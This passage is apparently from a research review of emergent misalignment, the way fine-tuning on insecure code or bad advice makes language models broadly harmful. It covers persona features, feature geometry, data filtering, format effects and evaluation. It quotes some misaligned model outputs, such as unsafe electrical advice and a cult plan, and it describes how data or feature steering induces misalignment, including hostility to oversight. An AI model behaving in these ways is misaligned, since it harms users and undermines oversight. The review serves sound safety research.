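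No single latent reproduced the behaviour of a fine-tuned model. GPT-4o with the toxic persona latent added recommended illegal acts in 54% of the relevant tests but gave no wrong answers in the factual tests. The models trained on bad advice gave wrong answers in 61% to 92% of the factual tests. The feature that best explains the broad harm therefore does not by itself produce the behaviour that the training data taught, which suggests that the broad harm and the taught behaviour are separable inside the model.

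Training on bad car advice can strengthen the toxic persona feature because a stronger feature makes the wrong answers more probable, which lowers the training loss. Adding the feature's direction to the original model, without updating any weights, lowered the loss on every set of incorrect advice and raised it on almost every set of correct advice. The feature also affects how the model talks about money, politics and people, so those answers change too.

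This is the study's best evidence for how the spread happens, and it fits the accumulation account at least as well as the inference account. An optimiser that follows the loss would activate the latent whether or not the model had inferred anything about who wrote the advice. The test doesn't show why the latent helps to predict wrong advice, though the two may lie close together in the model's internal space. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* proposes one rival reading of the persona evidence, that fine-tuning weakens a model's ability to keep characters apart.

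The evidence about when the link formed is also incomplete. Because the autoencoder learned its latents from the base model, the toxic persona direction must have existed before post-training. But an autoencoder trained this way would have trouble finding a feature that post-training had created. The loss test used the finished chat model, so it does not show that the direction would have helped the base model predict bad advice.

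### Features that fall during fine-tuning

Fine-tuning on bad advice also makes some latents less active. OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* examined the 1,000 latents whose activation fell most. Many were related to giving advice or answering questions. The one with the largest drop was most active on instructional web text written in a tone like ChatGPT's and, in conversations, on the token that marks the start of the assistant's reply. Restoring this "assistant persona" latent brought misalignment below 1% in all the misaligned models, and less than 1% of their answers were incoherent.

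Removing many of the latents that restored good behaviour caused little misalignment in a healthy model, whereas the toxic persona latent could both cause misalignment and reverse it. Emergent misalignment in GPT-4o therefore seems to involve both a stronger bad character and a weaker default one.

### Repair with a few good answers

The team found that misalignment was easy to reverse on their test. The GPT-4o model trained on insecure code initially scored 17.7%. They fine-tuned it on secure code in batches of four, and after about 120 examples its score was 0.1%, which came from a single ambiguous answer. Fine-tuning on correct health advice, which is unrelated to code, reduced the score to 0.5% almost as quickly. In their summary of the study, the researchers say full suppression took 200 examples.

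The speed of this repair suggests that the harmful training had mostly changed which existing behaviour the model favoured. But on a broader set of tests, some bad behaviours remained above their original levels after 180 steps. The model repaired with health advice still wrote more insecure code than the one repaired with secure code, and its toxic persona latent remained more active than it was originally. A low misalignment score on ordinary prompts also doesn't rule out misbehaviour on prompts that resemble the original training data.

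The latent may be more useful as a warning. In the mixed-data experiments, its activity rose substantially when only 5% of the examples were bad, although the model still scored 0% on the misalignment test. It also separated every aligned model from every misaligned one in the main set of fine-tuned models. But the team had selected the latent using many of those models, so this result is weaker evidence of how well it would work on an unfamiliar kind of bad data.

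### Human-written mistakes

Language models generated almost all of these training sets. To see whether ordinary human errors have the same effect, the team fine-tuned GPT-4o on vulnerable functions from public software projects, poor answers to mathematics problems and faulty question-and-answer pairs, along with better versions of each. Some of the models seemed misaligned after five to ten training steps, but they were also becoming incoherent. Once the team set a limit on incoherence, less than 1% of answers were misaligned for every dataset.

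The bad human data produced only slightly more misalignment than the good data, and neither activated the toxic persona latent much. A model trained on harmless Python functions advised a user with a trespassing neighbour to urinate on the lawn to "assert dominance". When GPT-4o reworded the human answers, often so slightly that the changes were hard to see, models trained on the reworded answers were less incoherent and less misaligned. The team suspects that training on text unlike anything GPT-4o would write caused the problem, rather than the errors in the text. They do not rule out that more plainly malicious human writing could have a real effect.

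Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) tested that possibility more directly in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*. They asked which web documents correspond to the harmful features and whether training on those documents would make a model misaligned.

### Persona features in four open models

Vetter and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B, Gemma 2 9B and Gemma 3 27B on subtly harmful medical, legal or security answers. Between 17% and 35% of the fine-tuned models' answers were misaligned. To find the features involved in the misalignment, they compared each misaligned model with one trained on good answers in the same subject, so that changes due to the subject would cancel out.

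About a fifth of the 126 candidate features selected for their suspicious descriptions caused misalignment when added to a well-behaved model. A "harmful jailbreak persona" feature in Gemma 3 had the largest effect, making 62% of answers misaligned, compared with 35% after harmful fine-tuning. The strongest features in the other models made between 16% and 35% of answers misaligned. Features chosen at random from the same pool almost never caused coherent misalignment, so steering alone does not explain the effect.

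| Model | Highest rate from steering one feature | Highest rate from fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 62% | 35% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 35% | 28% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 25% | 23% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 16% | 25% |

The size of a feature's change during fine-tuning did not predict how well it steered the model, which supports Dupre la Tour and Mossing's criticism of ranking features by activity. Vetter and colleagues also found that subtracting some of the features that caused misalignment did not remove it. As in GPT-4o, restoring features that had become less active often reduced misalignment. Strengthening one related to the assistant's role reduced misalignment in the medical Llama model from 23% to under 2%.

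The researchers then measured how strongly 23 of the harmful features responded to a million web documents from the Olmo 3 training corpus. Many of the documents with the strongest responses described fictional villains or coercive control, including first-person accounts of abuse and stories in which vigilantes presented their violence as self-defence. Other features responded to irony and mockery on almost any subject. The documents came mainly from blogs, opinion pieces and fan pages about fictional characters, so a filter that removed only explicit instructions for harm would miss much of this material.

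These matches do not prove that such documents created the features. The four models' pretraining data is not public, and the Olmo corpus is only a stand-in for it. To test this directly, researchers would have to remove the documents before pretraining and see whether the features still formed.

### When villain stories cause misalignment

Training on the raw documents strengthened the intended feature in 21 of 23 cases, but it did not produce a coherent misaligned assistant, and the models often began to write like web pages. Vetter and colleagues then took documents for three of the features. One model wrote a fitting user question for each document, and another removed menus and similar clutter while preserving the original content and tone. After training on these cleaned-up human texts, the highest misalignment rate was 4.6%, in a run where 32% of answers were incoherent.

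Results improved when GPT-4o-mini used the same documents only as inspiration for new questions and answers. Training on 1,000 of these synthetic pairs made 10.4% of Gemma 3's answers misaligned and just under 10% incoherent. Training Gemma 2 on pairs based on documents selected using Gemma 3's feature made 10.8% of its answers misaligned, so the effect was not specific to the model used to find the documents.

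Synthetic pairs based on random documents also caused some misalignment, up to 4.0% in Gemma 3. Across the four matched comparisons, the odds of a misaligned answer were about 2.3 times higher with the selected documents, so the subject matter contributed to the effect. But each comparison used only a few hundred answers to eight questions, and only one was clearly significant on its own.

The experiment does not show whether the synthetic pairs worked because they were in question-and-answer form or because a language model phrased them. Vetter and colleagues say that, to their knowledge, nobody had shown emergent misalignment from fine-tuning on human-written data. The chemistry forum experiment by Zhang and colleagues is a possible counterexample, since training on downvoted human answers produced more broad misalignment than training on upvoted ones. Those answers were already replies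 to questions, so form may be part of the explanation, but the human question-and-answer data in the OpenAI study had little effect.

Vetter and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning teaches the model to play the assistant as a character it learned in pretraining. A story about a villain can activate the relevant feature without training the model to answer users as that villain, whereas in a harmful reply to a user, the assistant is the villain. This would also fit the earlier experiment with speaker labels, in which the effects of training on insecure code spread much further when the writer was labelled "Assistant".

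## Why insecure code lies close to toxic language inside the model

*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* did not establish why learning to give bad advice strengthens GPT-4o's toxic persona latent. Minegishi, Furuta and colleagues (2026) propose an explanation in *Understanding Emergent Misalignment via Feature Superposition Geometry*. If insecure code and toxic language often appear together in the text a model learns from, the model may represent them with similar directions. Fine-tuning that strengthens one would then strengthen the other.

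### Superposition

A language model represents many more properties of text, or features, than its internal state has dimensions. In a space of n dimensions, only n directions can all be perpendicular to one another, so some features must have overlapping directions. Researchers call this superposition. It works because most features are absent from most text, so two overlapping features are rarely active at the same time. But when one feature is active, the features that overlap with it also appear slightly active, which is called interference.

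Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) showed in *Toy Models of Superposition* how co-occurrence affects the arrangement of features. They trained small networks to compress a list of feature values into two neurons and then reconstruct it. One experiment used six features in three pairs, with both features in a pair always active together. The network arranged the six directions like the corners of a hexagon, with each pair side by side. Features placed this close interfere, so when one is active its partner looks active too, but this does little harm because the partner really is active.

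However, the networks put co-occurring features side by side only when there was too little room to make them perpendicular. With four features in two pairs, the network made the features in each pair perpendicular. A larger network with ten neurons and two groups of ten features also kept the features within each group nearly perpendicular. When there was even less room, or when features were active more often, the network could merge a pair into a single direction, (a + b)/√2, which no longer distinguishes the two features.

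In the Wikipedia experiment by Prieto and colleagues, related words clustered when the network was short of room, with 200 dimensions for 10,000 words, and clustered less when it had 800. The clusters came back when the researchers added weight decay, a common training penalty on large weights, because a network can reconstruct related words with smaller weights if they share directions. Clustering is therefore plausible in language models even if they are not short of room. *The Geometry of Concepts* (2024) found that sparse autoencoder latents with more similar directions tend to be active together, though the relationship was weaker in the first layer.

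Co-occurrence also makes different networks more likely to arrange features in similar ways, which would help explain why several model families become misaligned when trained on the same data. *Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025) trained ten networks on six features in two dimensions and compared which features ended up close together. The average correlation between networks was 0.47 when the features occurred in pairs and 0.18 when they were independent. With 90 features in 30 dimensions, the difference was smaller, with correlations of 0.25 and 0.17.

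### How one feature spills over into another

The argument that overlap causes spread needs only a few lines of algebra. Let *a* be the model's internal state, *dᵢ* the direction for insecure code and *dⱼ* the direction for toxic language, both of length 1. The strength of each feature is the inner product of the state with its direction:

sᵢ = a·dᵢ and sⱼ = a·dⱼ.

Suppose that the training loss falls as the insecure-code feature grows stronger. The loss depends on the state through sᵢ, so its gradient with respect to *a* lies along *dᵢ*, and a step that lowers the loss changes the state to

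a′ = a + αdᵢ,

where α is the size of the step. The toxic feature then changes by

a′·dⱼ − a·dⱼ = α(dᵢ·dⱼ).

Because both directions have length 1, dᵢ·dⱼ is their cosine similarity. If they are perpendicular, a push along one doesn't strengthen the other. In Gemma-2-2B, Minegishi and colleagues measured an average similarity to toxic features of 0.209 for insecure-code features and 0.047 for secure-code features. A push of size 10 along a typical insecure-code direction would strengthen a nearby toxic feature by about 2.1, while the same push along a secure-code direction would strengthen it by about 0.5. These effects differ by a factor of roughly four, but the difference in behaviour could be larger because a later layer can filter out small amounts of interference.

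The derivation is sound, but it simplifies a lot. The formula gives the spillover from a push along *dᵢ* alone. Training changes the model's weights, which moves the state along many directions at once, with different effects on different prompts.

### Similarity in five open models

Minegishi and colleagues tested the account on Gemma-2 models with 2, 9 and 27 billion parameters, Llama-3.1-8B and gpt-oss-20B. They fine-tuned the models with LoRA and counted the misaligned answers to the eight standard questions. They used published sparse autoencoders to find the relevant features. They gave the model code followed by an instruction to classify it as insecure or secure, recorded which latents were active on the last token, and kept the 100 latents whose activity best tracked each label. For toxic features, they compared text that scored at least 0.9 for toxicity with text that scored 0.1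 or less.

For each code group, they then averaged the highest similarities between its latents and the toxic latents. In all five models, insecure-code latents were closer to the toxic ones than secure-code latents were. In Gemma-2-2B, latents for incorrect health, career and legal advice were also closer to the toxic ones than latents for correct advice were. The pattern held in almost every layer they could examine, although they had autoencoders for only one layer of gpt-oss and three layers of the largest Gemma.

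These similarities are well above chance. In a space with Gemma-2-2B's 2,304 dimensions, the closest of 100 random directions to a given direction would typically have a cosine of about 0.05, roughly the value for secure code. In Llama-3.1-8B, the cosine for insecure code was 0.303. By comparison, *Llama Scope* (2024) placed 32,768 random directions in a space of the same size, and the closest pair had a cosine of 0.09.

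The researchers also tracked Gemma-2-2B as it was fine-tuned on insecure code. Its internal states on the test questions quickly moved towards the insecure-code latents, while their similarity to the secure-code latents stayed flat or fell. Misaligned answers became more common over the same period. We would expect this from spillover, but the shift in internal states may not have caused the rise in misaligned answers.

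How the researchers chose the latents is a more serious problem. At the last token of the classification prompt, the model is about to write "insecure" or "secure", so some latents may represent the verdict that something is bad rather than the vulnerability itself. A general feature for badness would put insecure code, wrong advice and abuse close together even if they never appeared in the same documents. Any latents in both the insecure and toxic groups would also inflate the average similarity, since each has a similarity of 1 with itself.

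The choice of autoencoder could have had a similar effect. The researchers used the smallest autoencoders available, with about 16,000 latents for Gemma. *Feature Hedging* (2025) found that an autoencoder with too few latents blends correlated features, so some of the measured overlap may come from the autoencoder rather than the language model.

It is also unclear how the toxic latents would produce the misaligned answers. The latents most strongly promoted swear words and mild insults such as "stupid". But Gemma-2-2B's misaligned answers included a plan to start a cult and a claim that women should focus on domestic roles, neither of which contains swearing. The explanation would also need to show how abusive language is linked to harmful aims.

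Minegishi and colleagues conclude that models whose insecure-code and toxic features are closer together are more prone to emergent misalignment. Five models are too few to show this, and Llama, which had the highest similarity, gave only 35 misaligned answers, fewer than the 56 that Gemma-2-2B gave after training on *secure* code. Secure code raised misalignment in several of the models. Spillover cannot easily explain that, because the secure-code features in Gemma-2-2B were no closer to toxic ones than expected by chance. General damage from fine-tuning is a more likely cause.

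### Filtering by distance to toxic features

If closeness to toxic features causes the spread, removing the closest training examples should reduce it. Minegishi and colleagues mixed secure and insecure code, measured how similar the model's internal state on each example was to the toxic directions, and removed the most similar half. They compared this filter with random removal and with filtering by a language model that rated how dangerous each example was. They also measured perplexity on insecure code, where lower perplexity means the model predicts the text better.

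| Training data for Gemma-2-2B | Misaligned answers | Perplexity on insecure code |
|---|---|---|
| Full mixture | 87 | 1.70 |
| Random half removed | 84 | 1.77 |
| Half removed by the judge | 59 | 1.82 |
| Half closest to toxic features removed | 57 | 1.76 |

Filtering by distance cut misaligned answers by 34.5%. The filter was arguably more effective than this figure suggests, because training on secure code alone still produced 56 misaligned answers. It removed almost all the misalignment that the insecure code had added. In Gemma-2-9B the filter worked even better, reducing misaligned answers from 62 to 27, compared with 53 after random removal.

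The advantage over the judge is much less convincing. A difference of two answers is well within sampling error, and the judge's instructions were poorly suited to the task. It was instructed to look for violence and hate, sexual content and criminal planning, and to ignore code that was "merely buggy or poorly written". A standard security scanner, or a judge instructed to look for vulnerabilities, would have been a fairer comparison.

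The geometric filter's advantage is clearer in the perplexity results. The model predicted insecure code about as well after geometric filtering as after random removal, and it did worse after the judge's filtering. The geometric filter may have removed examples that spread misalignment while keeping others that teach the coding task. But most of the tokens in an insecure program are ordinary code, so perplexity is a weak test of whether the model still writes vulnerabilities.

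A larger experiment gives better evidence that a filter can find harmful examples that a judge misses. In *Follow the Gradient*, Reddy, Abbas and colleagues (2026) used Tulu 3, a general instruction dataset of 939,343 examples. They estimated the weight update that each example would cause and removed the 20% whose updates most resembled those from unsafe answers. Automated jailbreak attacks succeeded 37% of the time against a small Qwen model trained on the rest, compared with 47.7% after training on the full dataset and 47.3% after filtering by a judge. Removing more data didn't always help. In a small Llama model, removing 20% reduced the attack success rate from 38% to 30%, but removing 40% brought it back to 39%. These attacks test whether a model refuses harmful requests, so the results don't show that the same filter would prevent emergent misalignment.

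### Whether the overlap causes the spread

Minegishi and colleagues acknowledge that their evidence is mainly correlational, because they did not move the features closer together or further apart to see whether behaviour changed. Other experiments test parts of the causal explanation, and several count against its simplest form.

The security-class control from the original insecure-code study, in which users asked for insecure code for a class, is the hardest result to reconcile with the idea that insecure code lies close to toxic language inside the model. Models trained on this data still learned to write insecure code, so their toxic features should have grown stronger too. Yet GPT-4o showed no broad misalignment on the standard questions after this training. The explanation could still hold if the relevant feature were something like "insecure code that nobody asked for", but a model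 with that feature is already close to inferring the writer's intent.

Smaller models may fit the geometric account better. When Nadaf trained Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct on both datasets, the versions trained on the security-class data gave misaligned answers 4.5–8.0% of the time, compared with 1.8–5.2% for those trained on the ordinary insecure code. The security-class request did not protect that model, as one would expect if the code itself caused the change.

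Reddy and colleagues looked for the link in the weight updates. They collected misaligned answers from two models trained on insecure code, then compared the updates from those answers with the updates from a random insecure example and a random secure one. After the insecure-code training, the insecure example's update was the closer match 87% of the time in Mistral-Small-24B and 60% in Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, where 50% means no difference. Before the training, the figures were 43% and 55%. If an existing overlap had driven the spread, it should have been visible before the training, but it was weak in Qwen, and in Mistral the secure examples were closer. However, the method examined only the last four blocks of each network, so it could have missed an overlap in the middle layers, where Vetter and colleagues found the features that could steer misalignment.

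Nadaf measured whether the first training step made misaligned answers more probable relative to good ones. A step on insecure code did, but a step on harmless chat did so slightly more. When the code was the same, the ordinary insecure-code request had only about 7% more effect than the security-class request. So training on one kind of text affects unrelated answers from the start, but very little of that effect is specific to bad data.

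When Nadaf blocked the persona directions in the activations, misaligned answers fell from 27.7% to zero, but the model also stopped learning the narrow behaviour. Removing the directions from the weight updates made almost no difference (26.6% against 26.7%), although it should have reduced misalignment if misalignment spread because the updates pointed along those directions. This test isn't decisive, because other weight changes could still have moved the activations the same way, and Nadaf's persona directions are not the toxic features that Minegishi and colleagues measured.

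Cosine similarity is symmetric, so the geometric account also predicts that training on toxic language should make a model's code less secure. In *SoK*, a review of security in AI coding tools, Wu, Li and colleagues (2025) found that fine-tuning on toxic comments raised vulnerable code by 34%, more than double the rise after benign fine-tuning. This result fits the prediction, but we would also expect it if the model had a general feature for bad behaviour.

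### What a direct test of co-occurrence would need

Minegishi and colleagues suggest, as an intuition, that insecure code and toxic language occur together, but they don't measure it. This is plausible for hacking forums, where exploits and abuse may appear on the same page, but less obvious for tutorials and ordinary software, which contain many vulnerabilities that their writers didn't notice.

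The first step would be to count. In an open pretraining corpus, researchers could label each document for insecure code and for toxic language, and calculate the phi coefficient, one of the measures used in *The Geometry of Concepts*:

φ = (n₁₁n₀₀ − n₁₀n₀₁) / √[(n₁₁ + n₁₀)(n₀₁ + n₀₀)(n₁₁ + n₀₁)(n₁₀ + n₀₀)].

Here n₁₁ is the number of documents with both features, n₀₀ the number with neither, and n₁₀ and n₀₁ the numbers with only one. A φ of zero means the features are unrelated. The account holds only if φ is higher for insecure code than for secure code.

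The similarity of directions inside a model cannot replace this count. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (2026) found that similarity did not show which latents jointly represented colours, days or temperatures, but some measures of joint activity did. Apollo Research's *SAE feature geometry is outside the superposition hypothesis* argues more generally that superposition leaves much of the arrangement of features unexplained. The review *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) notes that the arrangement depends on the training objective as well as the data.

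Some overlaps may also arise by chance and differ between models. Minegishi and colleagues suggest that number sequences can pass on a preference for owls because some numbers lie near owl features. This transfer works only between models with the same base model. Chance overlaps would explain that limit better than co-occurrence in ordinary text, which should affect any model trained on similar text.

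To show that co-occurrence causes the link, researchers would have to change how often toxic language and insecure code appear together before pretraining. They could train several models on a normal corpus and several more on a version with the toxic passages near insecure code swapped with harmless passages from elsewhere. The total amounts of toxic language and insecure code would have to stay the same, because earlier work discussed by Minegishi and colleagues suggests that models represent toxic language more distinctly when they see more of it. *Alignment Pretraining* shows that controlled changes to pretraining data are feasible, though it varied what the text said about AI rather than which features appeared together.

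All the models would then go through the same post-training and the same fine-tuning on insecure code. If the account is right, those trained on the altered corpus should have less similar directions for insecure code and toxic language and become less misaligned. Another set of models could be trained on a corpus that pairs toxic language with secure code instead. If fine-tuning on secure code then made those models broadly misaligned, the result would be very hard to explain except by co-occurrence.

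## The same content in a different format

Every answer in the insecure-code dataset is code, and every answer in the bad-advice datasets is advice to someone who asked for it. In each case harm and format are correlated features, so the data don't show whether the harmful behaviour is limited to that format. Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, argue that emergent misalignment is ordinary generalisation from the training data. On their account, a fine-tuned model behaves worst on prompts whose internal representations are similar to those of its training prompts, and much of that similarity comes from format.

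### Distance from the training data

To test this, Li and colleagues needed far more than the eight standard questions. They took 2,000 prompts from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare chatbots, and had a small Qwen model, instructed to be evil, answer them. They kept the 822 that drew a clearly harmful answer, so that every prompt in the test was one that could draw a harmful answer.

They then fine-tuned six chat models on insecure code or on bad medical, financial or sports advice, in 12 combinations of model and dataset. For each test prompt x, they calculated

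d(x) = 1 − cos(h(x), μ),

where h(x) is the model's internal state at the last token of the prompt and μ is the average state over the training prompts. Both come from the chat model as it was before the harmful fine-tuning.

The further a prompt was from the training data, the less harmful the fine-tuned model's answers tended to be. The rank correlation averaged −0.73 over the 12 combinations. In the original models it was −0.07, so the pattern came from the fine-tuning. The pattern also fits the earlier models trained on number sequences, which misbehaved mostly when a question looked like their training data.

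The correlation of −0.73 overstates how well distance predicts a single answer. Li and colleagues sorted the prompts by distance, put them in groups of up to 20 and correlated the group averages, which hides most of the variation between individual prompts. They also used whichever layer gave the strongest correlation, although many other layers showed the same pattern.

Using a model's internal states on each question before harmful fine-tuning, Zhang and colleagues could predict 20–50% of the variation in the questions' alignment scores afterwards. They could also make predictions from the pretrained base model's states, not only the chat model's, so some of what determines where the harm spreads is already in place before post-training.

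A test prompt's distance from the training data may partly be a proxy for how open-ended the prompt is. A request for advice leaves more room for a harmful answer than a request for a translation, and in the three advice datasets the more open-ended test prompts were closer to the training data. Askin and colleagues had a language model rate how easily each prompt allowed a coherent harmful answer, and found that fine-tuned models gave more misaligned answers to prompts with higher ratings. But openness can't explain the result for insecure code, where Li and colleagues found no strong link between how open-ended a prompt was and how close it was to the training data.

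Distance also has almost no correlation with how small changes in wording affect harmfulness. Li and colleagues added one or a few random tokens to the end of the eight standard questions, in 200 variations, and sampled 30 answers to each version. The meaning barely changed, yet the spread in harmfulness between versions of the same question averaged 51 to 74 points out of 100, depending on the model.

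A direction v worked better. It was fitted by regression so that (x − μ)·v predicts harmfulness on the 822 prompts, where x and μ are states averaged over the answer instead of taken at the end of the prompt. The predictions correlated with the effect of the random tokens at 0.53 to 0.75. So the model's states contain information about which wordings lead to harmful answers, but a single distance discards it. The result is also a reason for caution about misalignment rates based on eight fixed wordings, since a stray token can change the score on a question a lot.

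### Rewriting the training data

Bad advice usually causes more misalignment than insecure code, and Li and colleagues suspected that format was one reason. They rewrote bad medical advice and a dataset of unpopular aesthetic preferences as code, and rewrote insecure code as advice. In one medical example, the assistant wrongly tells a user that a new exercise routine and dietary supplements rule out giving blood for at least six months. The code version is a programming task with fields such as "takes_dietary_supplement".

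After rewriting, the rate of misaligned answers to the standard questions fell by an average of 52.5%. The distance account predicts this drop for the two datasets that became code, because the standard questions are in conversational English and rewriting moved the training data further from them.

The result for insecure code is harder to interpret because the paper gives two conflicting accounts of it. The results section reports a drop for every model and dataset, including the change from code to advice, but the introduction says the advice format causes more misalignment than the code format. If the results section is right, distance from the test questions can't explain the drop, since advice resembles them more than code does.

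Rewriting may also have changed more than the format. In the published example of insecure code turned into advice, the assistant recommends a pattern for checking web addresses, points out the unescaped dot that makes it faulty, and calls the dot "fine". The original code has the same flaw with no comment. The advice is still bad, but it no longer hides the flaw, and that concealment may be much of what makes insecure code look malicious. Similarly, a false medical rule inside a function no longer misleads a patient who asked about their own health. The experiment is good evidence that presentation matters a great deal, but weaker evidence that format alone is responsible.

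### The dispute over a shared direction

In 2025, Soligo, Turner and colleagues argued that models made misaligned by training on different datasets end up with nearly the same internal direction for misalignment. They found these directions by subtracting average activations. According to Li and colleagues, the directions from different datasets mostly had cosine similarities above 0.8. Nadaf writes that removing such a direction cut one model's misaligned answers from 17% to 0.25%. If the claim held generally, a developer could detect or remove emergent misalignment without knowing which data caused it.

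Nadaf points out that this evidence is limited because the agreement is among models that were all small updates to a single released model. Soligo and colleagues themselves cautioned that finding one effective direction does not rule out a more complex representation.

Li and colleagues repeated the comparison with datasets in other formats and averaged the similarities over the models' layers.

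| Model | Training sets compared | Average cosine similarity |
|---|---|---|
| Olmo-3.1-32B | Medical advice and financial advice | 0.77 |
| Olmo-3.1-32B | Medical advice and insecure code | −0.04 |
| Olmo-3.1-32B | Financial advice and insecure code | 0.18 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | Medical advice and aesthetic preferences | 0.80 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | Medical advice and the same advice as code | 0.46 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | Medical advice and aesthetic preferences as code | −0.12 |

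Datasets of dangerous medical advice and of a fondness for out-of-tune recorder solos produced very similar directions when both were conversations. The similarity disappeared when the aesthetic preferences were expressed as code, so much of the reported agreement seems to depend on a shared conversational format. Content also has some effect, since the direction from medical advice had a similarity of 0.46 with the direction from its code version.

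They then tried using one dataset's direction to repair a model trained on another. The Olmo model trained on bad medical advice gave misaligned answers 4.48% of the time. Removing its own direction reduced this to 1.30%, but removing the direction from the insecure-code model raised it to 15.28%. Removing a nearly perpendicular direction should have made little difference, so the insecure-code direction may overlap with something that was suppressing the medical model's bad behaviour. This was a single test on one model, without a random direction as a control, so general damage could also have contributed.

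Bakman and colleagues also found nearly perpendicular directions, but in models that had become misaligned through training on different sets of correct answers. They conclude that there is no single "evilness" vector. Their result is weaker evidence about harmful datasets, though, because misapplied good advice may cause misalignment in a different way.

A direction can still be useful within one dataset. *Actionable Activation Directions for Detecting and Mitigating Emergent Misalignment* (2026) extracted a direction from each of four models trained on insecure code. Subtracting this direction reduced misaligned behaviour outside the coding task by 21 to 51 percentage points. Adding it to the original models had little or no effect, so the direction helped sustain the behaviour but could not produce it alone.

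GPT-4o's toxic persona latent influenced misalignment from both code and advice, which is a reason not to read too much into the negative result. The two findings are compatible because a difference of averages captures everything that distinguishes a model's bad answers from its good ones, including style and subject, whereas a sparse autoencoder is designed to separate these. Two models could therefore share a harmful feature even though their overall directions differ.

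### Fine-tuned models and models told to be evil

Li and colleagues also use distance to argue against the persona explanation. They compared four models fine-tuned on insecure code with the original versions under two kinds of prompt, one instructing the model to be evil and the other containing eight examples of harmful answers. This time they used all 2,000 prompts, because an evil instruction had helped select the 822.

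Li and colleagues reason that if fine-tuning had simply given the model a general evil persona, its harmful answers would be distributed like those of a model instructed to be evil. After fine-tuning, the correlation between distance and harmfulness averaged −0.75. It was −0.08 with the instruction to be evil and +0.43 with the examples.

The correlation for the evil instruction varied widely between models, which the average doesn't show. It was +0.69 in Gemma and −0.66 in Olmo. The Olmo figure is about the same as after fine-tuning (−0.65), so the test doesn't distinguish an evil persona from fine-tuning in that model.

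Even where the test works, it is evidence only against a complete and uniform change of persona, not against the mixture of personas that Evans described. A harmful persona that becomes more active on prompts near the training data would also produce the correlation that Li and colleagues found.

Distance also doesn't explain what kind of harm spreads. It can help explain why a model trained on insecure code behaves worse on one question than on another, but not why the model praises dictators instead of, say, making careless factual errors. Explaining that still requires some link between insecure code and other kinds of harm, whether through a persona or overlapping features.

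### Answer length and re-alignment

Answer length is another surface feature whose effect can be mistaken for that of good or bad content. OpenAI's team repaired a misaligned GPT-4o with about 120 good answers. *An Emergent Mirage* tested how durable such repairs are by training Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct on risky financial advice, then on safe advice, then on risky advice again. GPT-4o wrote the safe answers to the same 6,000 questions as the risky ones.

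Misalignment dropped sharply after only 40 safe examples. The repaired model stayed aligned when the risky training resumed if the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones, but the researchers could misalign it again once they matched the lengths. They saw similar trends with medical advice.

The paper is inconsistent about which finding depended on length. Its abstract says that after controlling for length, rapid re-alignment largely disappears, while its results section reports only that the repaired model is no longer immune. The evidence that length caused the apparent immunity is clearer than the evidence that it caused the rapid re-alignment. Another limitation is that all the experiments used one model.

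Length could matter in at least two ways. A long answer contains more tokens to learn from, so 40 long answers can provide much more training than 40 short ones. Every safe answer was also long and every risky answer short, so the model could learn to associate length with safety. A third phase of short, risky answers might then teach it to be risky only when it answers briefly. The study does not distinguish between these possibilities.

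Askin and colleagues provide independent evidence that repair is easy, but their results don't show that 40 examples are enough. They took models misaligned on one combination of topic and task and fine-tuned them on good answers from each of the other combinations separately. Most of these fine-tuning runs brought misalignment close to zero. The task made little difference to repair, although it did affect the spread of misalignment.

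*An Emergent Mirage* also failed to confirm a proposed internal warning sign. Earlier work had reported that the direction of a model's low-rank adapter turns abruptly at about the time misalignment appears. In the new experiments, one such turn occurred near step 200 of the first phase, but it did not coincide with a change in misaligned answers, and later phases showed no similar turn.

### What the standard score counts

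Format can also carry over from the training data into the answers and raise the misalignment score by itself. Hao and Andrews (2026), in *We need a better way to evaluate emergent misalignment*, fine-tuned a small Qwen model on ordinary datasets and read the answers that the standard judge had marked as misaligned. Some answered personal questions in JSON or SQL, which are formats for data and database queries. A model trained on fiction answered a beginner's question about scuba diving with a long comic monologue. Another model told a user that it was safe to put a metal rod into one hole of an electrical outlet, apparently because it wasn't capable enough to answer correctly.

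Hao and Andrews count none of these as emergent misalignment, a term they reserve for a change in the model's general character rather than a habit carried over from training or a loss of knowledge. When they described the training data to the judge and told it to look only for that change, the rates fell. Small effects remained for the finance and fiction datasets on some types of question. The distinction is reasonable but depends on judgement, and a user who follows the advice about the outlet suffers the same harm whatever the cause.

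The cut-off score is another source of error. Gupta and colleagues rescored answers from a model trained on bad legal advice. The misalignment rate was 26.9% if a score of exactly 30, the usual cut-off, did not count as misaligned and 42.0% if it did. Language models tend to give round numbers, so many answers score exactly 30. Averaging over all the scores the judge might have given, weighted by their probabilities, produced a rate of 32.7% under both rules.

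### Harmful datasets and matched controls

Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, built a benchmark to address several of these problems at once. They fine-tuned eight open models on 13 datasets known to cause emergent misalignment. For 12 of the datasets, they also trained each model on good answers to the same prompts. Insecure code had no matching set of good answers, so they used secure code, which shares less than 5% of its prompts.

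The benchmark replaces the single misalignment score with eight behaviours: deception, discrimination, hallucination, sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), abusive content, dangerous content, hostility to human oversight, and help with weapons of mass destruction. It has 3,202 test items and leaves out any from the same subject as the training data. A model trained on insecure code, for example, gets no credit or blame for writing malware. For each behaviour, the researchers calculated

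Δ = (r′ − r) / (1 − r),

where r is the rate of bad answers before fine-tuning and r′ the rate afterwards. If the rate rises from 20% to 40%, Δ is 0.25, because the model has covered a quarter of the distance to the worst possible result.

The average shift was 0.233 after harmful training and −0.023 after training on the controls, so almost all of the effect came from the answers rather than the prompts or fine-tuning itself. Lost capability explains little of the effect. Models trained on harmful data lost an average of 1.4 percentage points on tests of science knowledge, mathematics and instruction following. For the four behaviours where ignorance could look like misalignment, the correlation between lost capability and the size of the shift was never stronger than −0.27.

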